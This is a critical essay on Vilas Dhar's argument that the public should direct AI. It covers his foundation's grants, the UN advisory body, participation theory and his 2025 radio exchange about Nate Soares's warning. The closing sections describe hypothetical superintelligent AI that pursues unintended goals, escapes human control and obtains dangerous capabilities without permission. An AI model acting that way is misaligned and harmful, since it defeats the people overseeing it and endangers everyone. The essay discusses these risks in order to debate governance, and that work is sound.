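# Vilas Dhar on public-interest and human-centered AI

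## Who Vilas Dhar is and how his argument began, 2019 to 2023

Vilas Dhar trained as a lawyer and computer scientist and has led the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American funder of AI and data projects, since 2020. He argues that AI will benefit people broadly only if the public directs it. By that he means nonprofits, community groups and the people AI systems affect should share in decisions that companies and governments now make largely among themselves.

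Dhar earned degrees in bioengineering and computer science from the University of Illinois in 2004, according to The Grainger College of Engineering's *Shaping Our Shared Digital Destiny*, and later a law degree from New York University and a master's in public administration from Harvard. In Roadtrip Nation's *Vilas Dhar*, he recalls using AI, in his first computing project, to recover the untold histories of communities in East St. Louis.

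He and his brother Vikas later founded a law firm in Boston, Dhar Law. Washington University's *Attorney Aids Developing Countries* (2012), a profile of Vikas, describes the firm's primary focus as business law and litigation, and says the brothers did nonprofit work alongside it, much of it without charge. Profiles that call it a public interest firm, such as the Berggruen Institute's *Vilas Dhar*, therefore overstate that side of its work. Vilas handled mergers, acquisitions and early-stage investments and chaired the pro bono committee, according to Drupal's *vilas*, a software-conference profile from about 2010.

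The firm also paid for his next venture, the Next Mile Project, an incubator for social-change organisations. It gave nonprofits free legal and professional services, a shared workspace on the Boston waterfront, mentoring and a source of funding, according to Idealist's *Next Mile Project*. The incubator changed hands in January 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Vilas Dhar*. Its premise was that nonprofits lack expertise that businesses routinely buy, and Dhar later made much the same point about data scientists.

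The foundation's money comes from technology publishing. Patrick J. McGovern, who died in 2014, founded International Data Group (IDG), the publisher of *Computerworld*, *Macworld* and *PCWorld*. In January 2017 the conglomerate China Oceanwide and the investment firm IDG Capital agreed to buy IDG. According to the press release in AIwire's *China Oceanwide and IDG Capital Announce Agreement to Acquire IDG* (2017), the proceeds would go to a new foundation that would support neuroscience and information technology. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc* show that the foundation had about $1 million in assets in June 2016, took in $1.151 billion over the next twelve months, and held $1.53 billion at the end of 2024.

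Dhar was already a trustee in the year to June 2017, so he helped govern this money well before he became president. When the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced his appointment in 2020, it described itself as one of the first foundations devoted exclusively to AI, data science and society, a narrower mission than the original one.

Dhar's position is awkward because he argues for public control of technology from an institution that the public does not control. The foundation's 2024 filing lists five trustees, including Dhar and McGovern's son and daughter. The trustees still hold the endowment, but Dhar has at least recognised the problem in grantmaking. In an interview with NationSwell, a membership network for social-impact organisations, he said the foundation had moved away from receiving applications and ruling on them, and now plans programmes with civil society first.

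### The vocabulary

"Civil society" covers organisations that are neither government nor business, such as nonprofits, universities and community groups. Dhar uses "agency" to mean a person's ability to express their interests and influence the systems that affect them. He told NationSwell that people need "digital agency" as well as digital literacy. For example, if a landlord uses software to score rental applications, an applicant who understands how the score works has digital literacy. She also has agency if she can contest her score or help decide whether landlords may use such software.

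Human-centered AI is an approach that judges AI by its effects on people's dignity, choices and welfare, and gives people a say in its design. Others besides Dhar use the phrase. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman describes a growing community of researchers who want AI to amplify rather than erode human abilities. That is mainly an aim for designers. Public-purpose AI, or public-interest AI, is AI built, funded or governed to meet public needs, including those that markets do not serve.

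Dhar and his foundation often treat public-interest AI and human-centered AI as synonyms. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), which lists the year's grants, describes the recipients as organisations that champion "human-centered AI". A year later, the foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* describes grant recipients as organisations "advancing AI for public purpose". The two documents list the fields of work in almost the same words, and both include Jacaranda Health, Noora Health and Quill.org among the recipients.

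The surrounding language differs, though. The foundation's earlier release talks about dignity, safety and happiness, which concern how a system treats people, while the later one talks about giving communities power over the systems that affect their lives, which concerns who controls them. A system can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. A company might build a hospital triage tool that treats every patient with care and explains its decisions, but give patients and hospitals no say over what it changes next. A government might own and openly govern a fraud-detection system that humiliates the people it flags. Dhar wants to meet both goals, but his habit of swapping the labels makes the difference easy to miss.

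### The Bellagio essay of August 2023

Vilas Dhar, whom the Berggruen Institute lists as a practitioner in residence on AI, took part in a 2019 meeting on AI and philanthropy at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. In 2023 he looked back on the experience in an essay for a special edition of the centre's *Bellagio Bulletin*. The essay sets out most of the argument he has been making since.

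Dhar begins by noting that technology can create economic opportunity and let people connect and invent, yet almost 3 billion people are offline. He has trouble reconciling the two. By 2019, he writes, he could see AI and data science starting to change what societies value. He has since come to think they are also changing who holds power.

Dhar's next and most ambitious step is to argue that AI can loosen the link between capital and power. Historically, he says, the holders of capital had power because whoever controlled capital controlled technology. He thinks that with AI, power could depend on who controls the AI itself, and ordinary people could own it as well as have access to it. But he gives no reason why control of AI should become separate from control of capital, and the circumstances of 2023 hardly suggested that it would. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Designing a Future for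 AI in Society*, from the same special edition, notes that AI investments had dominated the technology world in the first half of that year.

By ownership, Dhar means that people everywhere, from his grandfather's village in India to the Illinois town where he grew up, can develop and use these technologies and influence how they are governed. His claim is therefore more modest than it first sounds, since it does not require villagers to hold shares in an AI company or legal title to a model. His definition leaves open what happens when those who do hold title disagree with them.

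Dhar fears that AI will cement existing inequalities. He worries that many people will find the technology too complex and too remote from daily life, and will drop out of public debate about it. Those who already have power over AI, and over society generally, would then monopolise it.

In Dhar's account, the powerful monopolise AI because everyone else has withdrawn. If he is right, teaching people about AI and inviting them into decisions should help a great deal. If the main obstacle is instead the price of chips and data centres, a village full of AI-literate farmers would still have little leverage over the company whose model they use. The remedies in the essay mostly fit the first diagnosis. He asks for a technical workforce that includes people from marginalised communities, digital literacy broad enough that everyone understands how AI affects their lives, and a shared language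 for discussing it. He also wants investment in technologies that serve public needs, which begins to address the second diagnosis, but he doesn't say how much or through which institutions.

Dhar also thinks that governing institutions designed before AI will not cope with it by default, and that lawmakers need education and new mechanisms for regulating the technology and holding its creators to account. His most specific demand, made elsewhere in the special edition and quoted by the Rockefeller Foundation, is that developers test models for their effects on people's lives, practices and communities before releasing them.

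The essay also records two conclusions Dhar drew from his time at Bellagio. One was that technology-focused foundations could not do this work alone and had to bring in frontline organisations from fields AI would change, such as health or human rights. The other was that, besides money, nonprofits needed people who could work with data and AI. His foundation later hired a team of data scientists and AI specialists to work directly with nonprofits.

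Dhar credits his fellow participants with showing him the need for leadership from diverse global viewpoints. It is less clear how diverse the Bellagio gatherings were. *Rockefeller Foundation Workshop on Responsible AI Futures* (Arora, 2019) reports that participants in a separate Rockefeller workshop there in October 2019 came from varied disciplines but primarily from the "Anglo-Saxon region", and that American concerns dominated the conversation. This does not contradict Dhar's memory of his own event, but it suggests that a meeting about global inclusion can easily leave out most of the world.

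### What he was arguing before 2023

Dhar's earlier statements mostly support the account in his essay, although he wrote it four years after the events and could easily have made the history neater than it was. When the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced his presidency in 2020, it quoted him calling for a "broad coalition of voices" to build resilient institutions for the digital age. He was still quite vague about who should decide what.

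Dhar was clearer in January 2021, when the World Economic Forum launched its Global AI Action Alliance to speed the adoption of trustworthy AI. Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, reported that he told the launch panel that AI technologies were not necessarily in the wrong hands but were "in too few hands to shape our common future". He wanted civil society to help choose the problems first, and product design to follow from that choice. He also wanted the discussion to move from ethical products to an ethical society that uses them. DeviThomas (2024), in *Watch the Future of AI for Nonprofits session with Vilas Dhar*, reported that in early 2024 he was still telling a nonprofit audience that ethical AI meant little to him apart from a fair society.

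Two months after the launch, Dhar co-wrote an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Philanthropy Needs to Prepare Itself for a World Powered by Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that includes both Bellagio conclusions. It urges foundations of every kind to hire data scientists and to learn about AI rather than leave it to a handful of technology funders. The same day, his foundation announced a merger with the Cloudera Foundation, which brought a $9 million endowment and, more relevant here, staff with expertise in data. Dhar was therefore acting by early 2021 on the lessons he later attributed to 2019, although this does not establish that he learned them at Bellagio.

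By 2023, Dhar's argument had changed mainly in its treatment of power. The earlier complaint about "too few hands" concerned numbers, and the people already in charge could accept it without much discomfort. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, for example, co-chaired the alliance with Dhar. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI* reports that the alliance ran on $500,000 from Dhar's own foundation. Its steering committee did include the head of an international trade union confederation, as well as business leaders and intergovernmental bodies. By the time of the Bellagio essay, Dhar was warning that the powerful would monopolise AI and asking for influence over governance as the remedy. His undated NationSwell interview, which mentions ChatGPT and so dates from late 2022 or after, has the same sharper tone. In it he asks whether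 institutions created after the Second World War are fit for the present, and describes technologists and policymakers as representatives of communities that have their own right to take part in decisions.

Dhar's argument did not develop in an entirely straight line. In an undated interview with The Grainger College of Engineering, he repeats the gentler line about needing more hands, and his main complaint is about unequal equipment. He says society has given private-sector engineers gleaming tools, while people working on hunger or climate change get the plastic shovels that children use for sand castles. This is an argument for access to better tools, but a nonprofit that has them may still have no influence over the firm that supplies them.

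The same gap appears in the examples in an essay Dhar wrote for *Illinois Storytellers* after he became president. He describes a harvest festival in Agrahara, his grandparents' village, where his uncle pulls out a smartphone to discuss the rice crop. Apps now help the farmers there choose planting days, check market prices and arrange transport. The story is evidence that technology can make farming less precarious, but nothing in it indicates that the farmers designed the apps or have any say over them.

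Other cases in the essay come closer to what he advocates. Khushi Baby, an Indian health organisation with 40 staff, developed its digital tools with community health workers, and the government of Rajasthan then expanded the work. Dhar reports that by November 2020 more than 60,000 health workers had used the platform to screen and follow up 14 million people for COVID-19. The International Wakashan AI Consortium, a group of technologists, linguists and native speakers, set out to build speech recognition for Indigenous languages, starting with Makah, which had 16 native speakers left. Here a community decides what the technology is for. The consortium built its system on TensorFlow, a machine-learning platform it could use because Google had chosen to release it.

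## The case for a seat at the table, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, two months after the Bellagio essay appeared, the UN Secretary-General named Dhar to his High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that was to recommend how countries could govern the technology together. Dhar had been asking for civil society to share in such decisions.

Sources give the UN AI Advisory Body either 38 or 39 members. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), includes terms of reference that provide for 38 members plus a "member Secretary". The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. He is presumably the secretary, which would explain the difference.

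The members came from 33 countries, and the Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* web page. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI, several government officials and many academics. Members from civil society included Nighat Dad, who ran the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, and Abeba Birhane, who advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability. All the members served in a personal capacity, and the UN's list identifies nobody with a trade union, a patients' group or a tenants' association. Dhar wants both civil society and affected communities to take part in decisions, but this body gave no seats to affected communities as such.

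The group consulted people outside its membership, though mostly experts. More than 500 experts joined its 18 sessions on particular issues, and organisations and individuals sent more than 250 written submissions.

Its report points out that 118 countries belong to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and argues that nobody can justify leaving so much decision-making to the technology sector. Two of its seven recommendations deal directly with who takes part in discussions. One is a twice-yearly policy dialogue at the UN. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute expertise in another. The other is a standards exchange, where civil society would join standards bodies, companies and scientists in debating how to measure and evaluate AI systems.

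Three more recommendations concern resources: a network of training centres, a framework for sharing data and a global fund. The group noted that developing countries host none of the world's top 100 computing clusters that can train large models, and cited estimates that building AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. These proposals at least address the price of chips, which Dhar's Bellagio essay had mostly passed over. The group also proposed a scientific panel and a small AI office within the UN, but not a new agency with enforcement powers.

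Most of this would include countries, but a government can join a UN dialogue without listening to its own citizens. Civil society could speak but would have no vote. The report records a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse all of it, so it would be unfair to attribute every line to Dhar. He did help present it at the UN's Summit of the Future that September, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. The UN has since set up the panel and the dialogue. CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance* reports complaints of unequal participation at the dialogue's first meeting.

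### The op-ed of September 2025

A year later Dhar made the case to general readers in *AI's development still depends on all of us*. Cameron Academy identifies *The Boston Globe* as the original outlet, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation lists the piece on its site under 8 September 2025. Dhar describes asking students at a high school in central Illinois what an AI-powered future would look like. One thought robots would do everything better than people, another wondered whether there would be jobs for people like her, and a third said, "It depends on us."

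Dhar agrees with the third student, and tries to explain why it does not depend on most people yet. AI already influences decisions about health care, education, credit and justice. Some systems repeat bias in hiring, reject insurance claims automatically or make flawed assessments in criminal cases. The people affected can rarely see how these systems work or influence the companies that build them. Dhar regards the failures as symptoms of missing public accountability rather than as anomalies, though he asserts this more than he argues for it. Much of his case depends on this claim, because engineers could repair anomalies without giving anyone else a say.

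He then turns to history. Factories brought 80-hour weeks and dangerous work until labour movements won the weekend, safety laws and bans on child labour. The internet made information easier to reach but also created an economy that trades in personal data, which he says is why Europe needed its General Data Protection Regulation. Social media gave millions of people a voice but eroded trust in institutions. Each technology arrived before the rules for it, and Dhar thinks this gap determined who benefited and who was harmed.

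All three cases support his point about timing, but only the factories support his point about participation. A privacy law can protect people who had no part in writing it, and he names no remedy for social media. Factory workers won the weekend because they could strike and the owners needed them, not because they were consulted. A patient whose insurer uses software to reject her claim has no comparable leverage over the insurer, let alone over the firm that wrote the software. If the factory is the right precedent, affected people need bargaining power as well as a chance to be heard.

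Dhar's proposals offer little of it. He says or implies who would act on each one, and the last column below is inferred from his wording.

| Proposal | Who would act | What affected people would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI literacy a basic part of education | Schools, with help from nonprofits | The ability to understand and question systems that affect them |
| Publish documents explaining high-impact systems' data, workings and monitoring | Lawmakers, by requiring it of companies | Information |
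| Keep a public registry of those systems | Lawmakers | Scrutiny by researchers and journalists on their behalf |
| Reward community-driven development in procurement and regulatory standards | Governments and regulators | Some influence over design, if buyers insist on it |
| Oversee AI as rigorously as financial audits | Corporate boards | Indirect protection |
| Require companies to disclose social outcomes | Investors | Information |
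| Ask about AI in city services and workplaces, and join local oversight efforts | Residents and employees | Answers, and perhaps some local influence |

Procurement looks like the most promising of these proposals, because a government can refuse to buy. A city that wanted software to screen benefit applications could require bidders to show that benefit recipients had helped decide which errors were tolerable. Dhar doesn't go into this kind of detail, and he doesn't say which systems count as high-impact, who would run the registry, or what would happen to a company that filed nothing. These details determine whether the proposals would bind anyone, though an op-ed has little room for them.

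Dhar wants AI literacy to teach people how algorithms shape their lives and how to question them, not just how to use a chatbot. He cites Finland's "Elements of AI" course as a model. *AI Literacy* (2026) describes participation in governance as the most neglected part of existing literacy frameworks, and defines it to include everything from submitting public comments to organising workers in industries that AI affects. Dhar's own advice about city councils and employers is at the milder end of that range.

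### Does sharing decisions make technology better?

Dhar expects the objection that this would slow innovation, and replies that it would prevent dead ends. He cites Wikipedia, saying that once it let anyone edit, it grew in breadth and accuracy faster than traditional encyclopedias could. He concludes that technologies that distribute decisions tend to be more adaptive, resilient and valuable.

Wikipedia is clearly broad, but Dhar gives no source for his claim about its accuracy. One success also cannot establish what he calls a "consistent" pattern without a look at the open projects that failed. Wikipedia differs, too, from the cases that worry him. Its editors are volunteers who make the product themselves, and any of them can undo a mistake in seconds, while a job applicant rejected by a hiring system did not volunteer and cannot reverse the decision.

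The Wikipedia example has a further difficulty. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that developers had already been training language software on Wikipedia for over a decade. They count this as a form of participation, unpaid work, and suggest that a banner on the site could tell contributors about it. So Wikipedia's volunteers control the encyclopedia but not the AI that other people make from it. Distributed decisions produced something valuable, but much of the value went to firms that give the volunteers no say in what they do.

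Other studies offer better evidence for Dhar's claim, but they support it only in part. *The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine participatory AI projects and credits one, in which patients and clinicians helped design medical AI, with reducing diagnostic bias and increasing trust. It also finds that involving communities early can expose cultural or ethical problems before they become entrenched. It concludes that whether such projects shift any power "remains contested". *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example. Large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s because involving users made office technology better and cheaper to develop. Consumers got improved products, but the people who helped design them were unlikely to gain any power.

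I would be a mistake to read these findings as a case against participation.

Companies may be able to profit from listening to people while keeping every decision for themselves, so an argument from innovation does not justify shared control. Dhar needs the argument from fairness for that, which holds that people should have a say in what governs them even when this has drawbacks.

### Being heard and having power

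Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, drew the standard distinction between the two. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. In the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein calls these tokenism because people may hear, speak and even sit on committees, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share or hold power only in the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

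Suppose a health insurer uses software to judge claims. The insurer informs patients if it publishes a description of the software, consults them if it surveys them, and placates them if it puts two of them on an advisory panel of twelve. Patients reach partnership when the insurer has to negotiate with them before changing the rules for rejecting a claim.

By this measure, most of the op-ed's proposals amount to informing, and the UN policy dialogue would offer consultation to civil society. Yet Dhar writes that inclusion means "putting power in the hands of the people most affected", which belongs near the top of the ladder, several rungs above what he proposes.

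The lower rungs can still be useful. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation worked there by overturning the planners' belief that the problem was ignorance. Anyone who puts AI literacy first, as Dhar does, should probably keep the case in mind.

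Another of her cases supports Dhar's position. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents objected to a plan for four playgrounds in a white district and two in a black one. An official answered with a long technical explanation that most of the residents could not follow, and they approved the plan. Dhar has long called for nonprofits to have data specialists, who would help people who, like these residents, have a seat at the table but no expert of their own.

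Governments have so far given the public little power over AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025) finds that the United States, Colombia and Australia all informed and consulted the public when developing AI policy but did little to involve or empower it. Neither the US nor Colombia documented how officials had responded to public comments. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports, and recommends rights to audit a system, contest its decisions and trigger a pause. Such rights would give the insurer's patients leverage closer to that of workers who can strike.

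Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to legitimise what it was going to do anyway. They contrast short consultations with long-term partnerships that aim at justice, and doubt that companies can easily sustain such partnerships. An AI product makes money by spreading to new places at little extra cost, whereas a partnership has to start again in each place and needs its own budget. This is a serious problem for Dhar's claim that democratic governance need not slow innovation, because sometimes it will.

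Birhane, who later served with Dhar on the UN body, and her colleagues still want participation to grow, but they warn that it has been misused before. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs, which gave their authority the appearance of local consent. The paper's other worry is that participatory exercises could replace democratic government and regulation. This applies less to Dhar, because he wants lawmakers to impose binding rules. His position is weaker on the question of who speaks for a community. He shifts between talking about civil society organisations and talking about the people affected, but a nonprofit can claim to represent tenants who never chose it and cannot remove it.

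Dhar's closest reply to these critics is that inclusion must be "a requirement, not a slogan". In All Tech Is Human's *Vilas Dhar profile interview* he also calls for "a radical shift in how we think about power". But when asked how to achieve this, he talks about global governance structures, access to digital infrastructure and better leaders. He names institutional inertia as the main barrier and says he addresses it by giving nonprofit boards, policymakers and global institutions the tools to understand AI. That would inform the people in charge without requiring them to give up any power.

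### How the foundation spends its money

Dhar can act on his argument through the foundation's grants. In 2024, the foundation gave $73.5 million to 144 organisations. Philanthropy News Digest's *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI* (2024) puts the number of countries at 11, while the foundation reported "more than 11" in its release. In 2025, it reported $75.8 million across 149 grants, with work in 13 countries. The average in both years was about half a million dollars.

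The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also reports "$500 million in grants over the past decade", but sources differ on what this figure covers. Cheney (2025), in *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*, describes it as the foundation's total grantmaking. The introduction to a 2026 interview, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, says over $500 million went "specifically toward AI as public infrastructure". Cheney's reading is more plausible, because the decade includes years before the foundation narrowed its mission to AI and data, and even the 2024 grant list includes $250,000 to Oxfam for emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank.

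Some grants directly support the kind of power Dhar writes about. TechTonic Justice, which helps low-income communities influence decisions about AI, received $100,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025. A charity linked to King's College London received $400,000 in 2024 for a clinic to train communities to govern their data and to test ways for the public to take part in AI design. Polaris, which works against human trafficking, received $450,000 for a project that includes data governance centred on survivors.

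These are a small part of the whole, however. TechTonic Justice's 2025 grant was about a third of one per cent of that year's total. Judging by the one-line descriptions, most of the money pays for tools, data and training. Recidiviz, for example, received $850,000 to expand AI tools in state prison and probation systems. The description mentions rehabilitation but no role for prisoners in deciding how officials use the tools, although they may have one that the single line omits.

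A private funder that wants to widen participation also has to choose whose participation to pay for. Sloane and colleagues make a related criticism of philanthropy in general, saying that short-term consultation is common among major foundations. They do not discuss Dhar's foundation, but his role as a funder raises the question of how independent the voices he helps to fund can be.

In the op-ed he recommends the AI Education Project and Tech Goes Home, a Boston group, and discloses that his foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, funds both. He does not mention that it gave $250,000 in 2024 to the Algorithmic Justice League, which he presents as a model of community-driven innovation. He also does not mention that it counts the UN's Global Digital Compact, his example of inclusive governance, among the efforts it supported that year. The foundation had published both facts, so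 he was not hiding them, but a newspaper reader would not have known.

The same overlap appears among those who praise the foundation. Its 2024 release quotes a senior official of UNESCO, which received $1.5 million that year. Its 2025 release quotes Gill, the UN technology envoy from the advisory body, and lists a $1 million grant to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The organisations best placed to judge the foundation's work therefore often have a reason to avoid criticising it. This does not show that a grant bought anyone's opinion, and many community groups could not afford to take part in AI policy without outside money.

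Dhar described joint planning with civil society to NationSwell. On Arnstein's ladder, this could be consultation or partnership, depending on whether the groups can change a decision that the foundation's staff and trustees want to keep. The published grant lists include recipients, purposes and amounts, but not who helped choose the grants.

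## Optimism and catastrophic risk in the debates of 2025

In both his grants and his op-ed, Dhar assumes that AI is worth having as long as the public can direct it. In September 2025 a radio host asked him about the view that nobody will be able to direct it, however widely people share the decisions. His kind of optimism helps explain his answer.

The Grainger College of Engineering begins its profile of Dhar by calling him an optimist. He opened the college's 2021 podcast *Engineering for Good with Vilas Dhar* by describing his "incredible optimism and enthusiasm" for the future. He thought society could "quite easily" give people working on hunger or climate change tools as good as those of commercial engineers. But even then, he thought technology would spread power only if people set out to make it do so.

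By 2025 Dhar was putting the condition first. In Context's *Q&A*, an interview with the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, he said that AI's promise gave him hope, though "only when it's directed by public, human, community-based interests". This claim about what AI could do under public direction leaves open how likely such direction is, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to turn out badly. Dhar himself is fairly gloomy about what will happen without public direction. In the Bellagio essay he called himself "a realist" because he thought society's default behaviour would not get it where it needs to be. In a February 2026 interview with the Indian newspaper Mint, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation republished, he predicted that markets focused on short-term profit would mostly use AI to displace workers.

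He also told Context that the structures of the AI future are taking shape now, and that failure to get them right "in the next five years" would change humanity's path for decades. *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (Dhar, 2026) describes how this could happen as contracts and access agreements pile up until the arrangement costs too much to undo. For instance, a hospital that has built its records and billing around one company's model will struggle to stop using it even if patients object.

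Dhar doesn't explain why the figure is five years. If he is right, governments are already behind. The UN launched its scientific panel and policy dialogue in September 2025, nearly two years after it formed the advisory body, and neither can make binding decisions. Dhar calls for "moral courage", which leaders would need, but he doesn't say what would make them show it.

### Hype, fear and two useful systems

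In *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point*, a TIME article of 25 September, Dhar (2025) argues that hype and fear have both misdirected AI policy. He describes three familiar stories: an evil mogul builds AI that nobody else can control, a machine outgrows its makers, and technology erases human flaws. He allows that each contains "a fragment of truth", but says they shape policy and investment while people overlook the uses that matter most.

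It is odd that Dhar includes the mogul, because he tells a version of that story himself. In his Bellagio essay he warned that the powerful would monopolise AI. In WNYC's *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence*, recorded within days of the TIME article, he said that if a few firms hold all the capacity to build these tools, "the rest of us really have no chance". Presumably he objects to blaming a villain for what he regards as a failure of institutions. He gives no comparable reason for setting aside the machine that outgrows its makers. The TIME article doesn't discuss whether this could happen, or how anyone would know.

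Dhar also does not show that fear has led to bad policy. His one precedent is social media, where governments believed the hype and regulated too late, so a little more fear might have helped.

Dhar gives two examples of uses of AI that more prominent stories overshadow. In California, AI scans camera feeds from fire-prone land, distinguishes smoke from morning fog, and can alert firefighters within minutes. In Rajasthan, the health organisation Khushi Baby has a model that predicts which households are most at risk of malnutrition. He says that directing health workers to those households has doubled the number of children they reach with lifesaving care.

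Both systems sound useful, but Dhar claims more for them than his evidence supports. He gives no baseline, period or study for the doubling. Health workers might have reached twice as many children because of the model, or because the programme hired more workers or expanded into new districts. An evaluator would have to compare similar districts with and without the model to separate these explanations. The doubling also refers to children reached, not lives saved, yet by the end of the article Dhar writes of "babies who live to see their first birthday".

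The fire example has a similar gap. An alert within minutes is valuable if it arrives before somebody would have phoned, and if crews aren't sent out because the system mistook fog for smoke. Dhar gives no figures for how often alerts beat phone calls, how often they are false, or how many fires were contained. He calls the two cases "proof" that AI can spare families preventable loss, but they are better described as promising uses whose effects he hasn't documented.

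Even if both systems work exactly as he says, that would not count against the fear of AI that is smarter than any human, because a program that recognises smoke has very little in common with such a machine. People can want programs like these and still oppose superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In presenting it, the institute also said that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems.

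Dhar's better argument is that attention and resources are limited. When a listener asked about energy, he told WNYC that the best community uses of AI are among the least energy-intensive, and that most of the electricity and water goes to large companies trying to build still more powerful models. He would rather apply existing AI to practical problems. But if smoke detectors and malnutrition forecasts don't depend on the race to build stronger systems, stopping that race would sacrifice little of what he values. His argument about neglected uses therefore gives some support to the people who want a ban, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

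### The exchange with Nate Soares

The WNYC host, Brian Lehrer, had interviewed Nate Soares a few weeks earlier. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, and had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lehrer introduced Dhar as the more optimistic guest and played him a clip of Soares, about 45 seconds long.

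In the clip, Soares argues that a future in which people are happy, healthy and free is "a narrow target". He says humans often miss it even though they run the planet and many of them are aiming for it. In his view, superintelligence makes the problem worse because developers don't know how to make AI act in ways people like or how to point it in a good direction. If they can't, it will probably go somewhere else.

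Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, just as a farmer can kill frogs by draining a marsh without hating them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the goals they intend. If engineers could do this reliably, a narrow target would be much less frightening, and the main question would be whose goals they chose, which Dhar has been asking since Bellagio.

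Lehrer then restated the argument in a way that made it easier for Dhar to answer on his own terms. Lehrer said that humans run the world badly but can at least talk to each other and correct their course, which may be impossible with a superintelligence. This version keeps the danger but drops the technical claim about aiming. Dhar was responding live to a summary, so it would be unfair to treat his reply as a considered rebuttal of the book.

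Dhar first conceded that people who hold this view, whom he had spent time learning from and debating, describe "a real and potential threat" that society should try to understand. He then suggested stepping away from "the science fiction of what superintelligence might be", because he thinks the fear draws on a more familiar feeling that people have already lost control over technology. He said he could hardly find anyone who felt they had a voice in what the internet or social media became. Adding "a little bit of science fiction" to that feeling, he said, gets you to where the doomers often start.

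Dhar still acknowledged the danger, saying that if people make the wrong choices about governance, he could "absolutely see a world where these tools get out of control". But he wanted to pair Soares's title with a second thought, "if we govern it, we thrive". In support, he mentioned AI that communities had helped to build, and again the health and wildfire tools. He finished by asking what people could do if they regained control and had guardrails in place.

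Dhar may well be right about why the fear appeals to people, but that has no bearing on whether Soares's argument is true. Soares bases his argument on what engineers can and can't do, so it would be just as strong or weak if the public had had a vote on how Facebook was designed.

"If we govern it, we thrive" has a related weakness. Suppose a citizens' assembly in which every affected community had a vote agreed on exactly what a superintelligent system should do, and every company accepted the result. That would be a triumph for Dhar's programme, but engineers would still need a method for making the system do what the assembly had decided, and Soares argues that they don't have one.

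### Governing by refusing to build

Dhar's slogan holds up better if governing can include stopping development. A government that can't make a superintelligence safe can still forbid companies to build one, or delay them until somebody has worked out how to build one safely. The Future of Life Institute statement, for example, asks for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition addresses Soares's question about control, and public buy-in is close to what Dhar means by consent.

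In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group accepts that superintelligence will come and wants the world to be ready for it.

It matters a good deal who decides on proposals like these. Companies that compete for investors have reason to keep building even when they are worried, and Dhar complains in TIME that venture capital rewards speed and scale. A public with real power over AI could be more patient. The UN's scientific panel, which he hoped would draw on experts beyond the large technology companies, could also help establish whether anyone knows how to control such a system. Dhar had a fairly strong answer available to Soares, that the public should govern AI because it might refuse to let anyone build the dangerous kind, but on the radio he talked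 about guardrails for AI that people do build.

He gave two examples of those guardrails, which he called "red lines". He said AI systems should never have autonomous control of lethal weapons, and should not make decisions about human welfare without human contact and engagement, and "potentially human control". The second is rather loose, since contact is very different from control. An official with forty seconds to approve each refusal of benefits is in contact with the decision, but the software effectively makes it.

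Dhar was firmer when David, a bioethics professor who called in, asked him to distinguish AI that supports human decisions from AI that replaces them. Dhar said he wouldn't want a system deciding things about his life unless a human controlled the final outcome. Both of his favourite examples meet that standard, because a firefighter or a health worker still decides what to do with the alert.

These rules would prevent real harm, but they only govern which jobs people give to AI. Soares is worried about a system that doesn't stay in the job it was given. A ban on giving it weapons is little protection if it can get them, or something equally dangerous, without permission. Dhar was offering examples, not a complete list, so he could answer Soares by adding a red line against building systems that nobody can reliably control.

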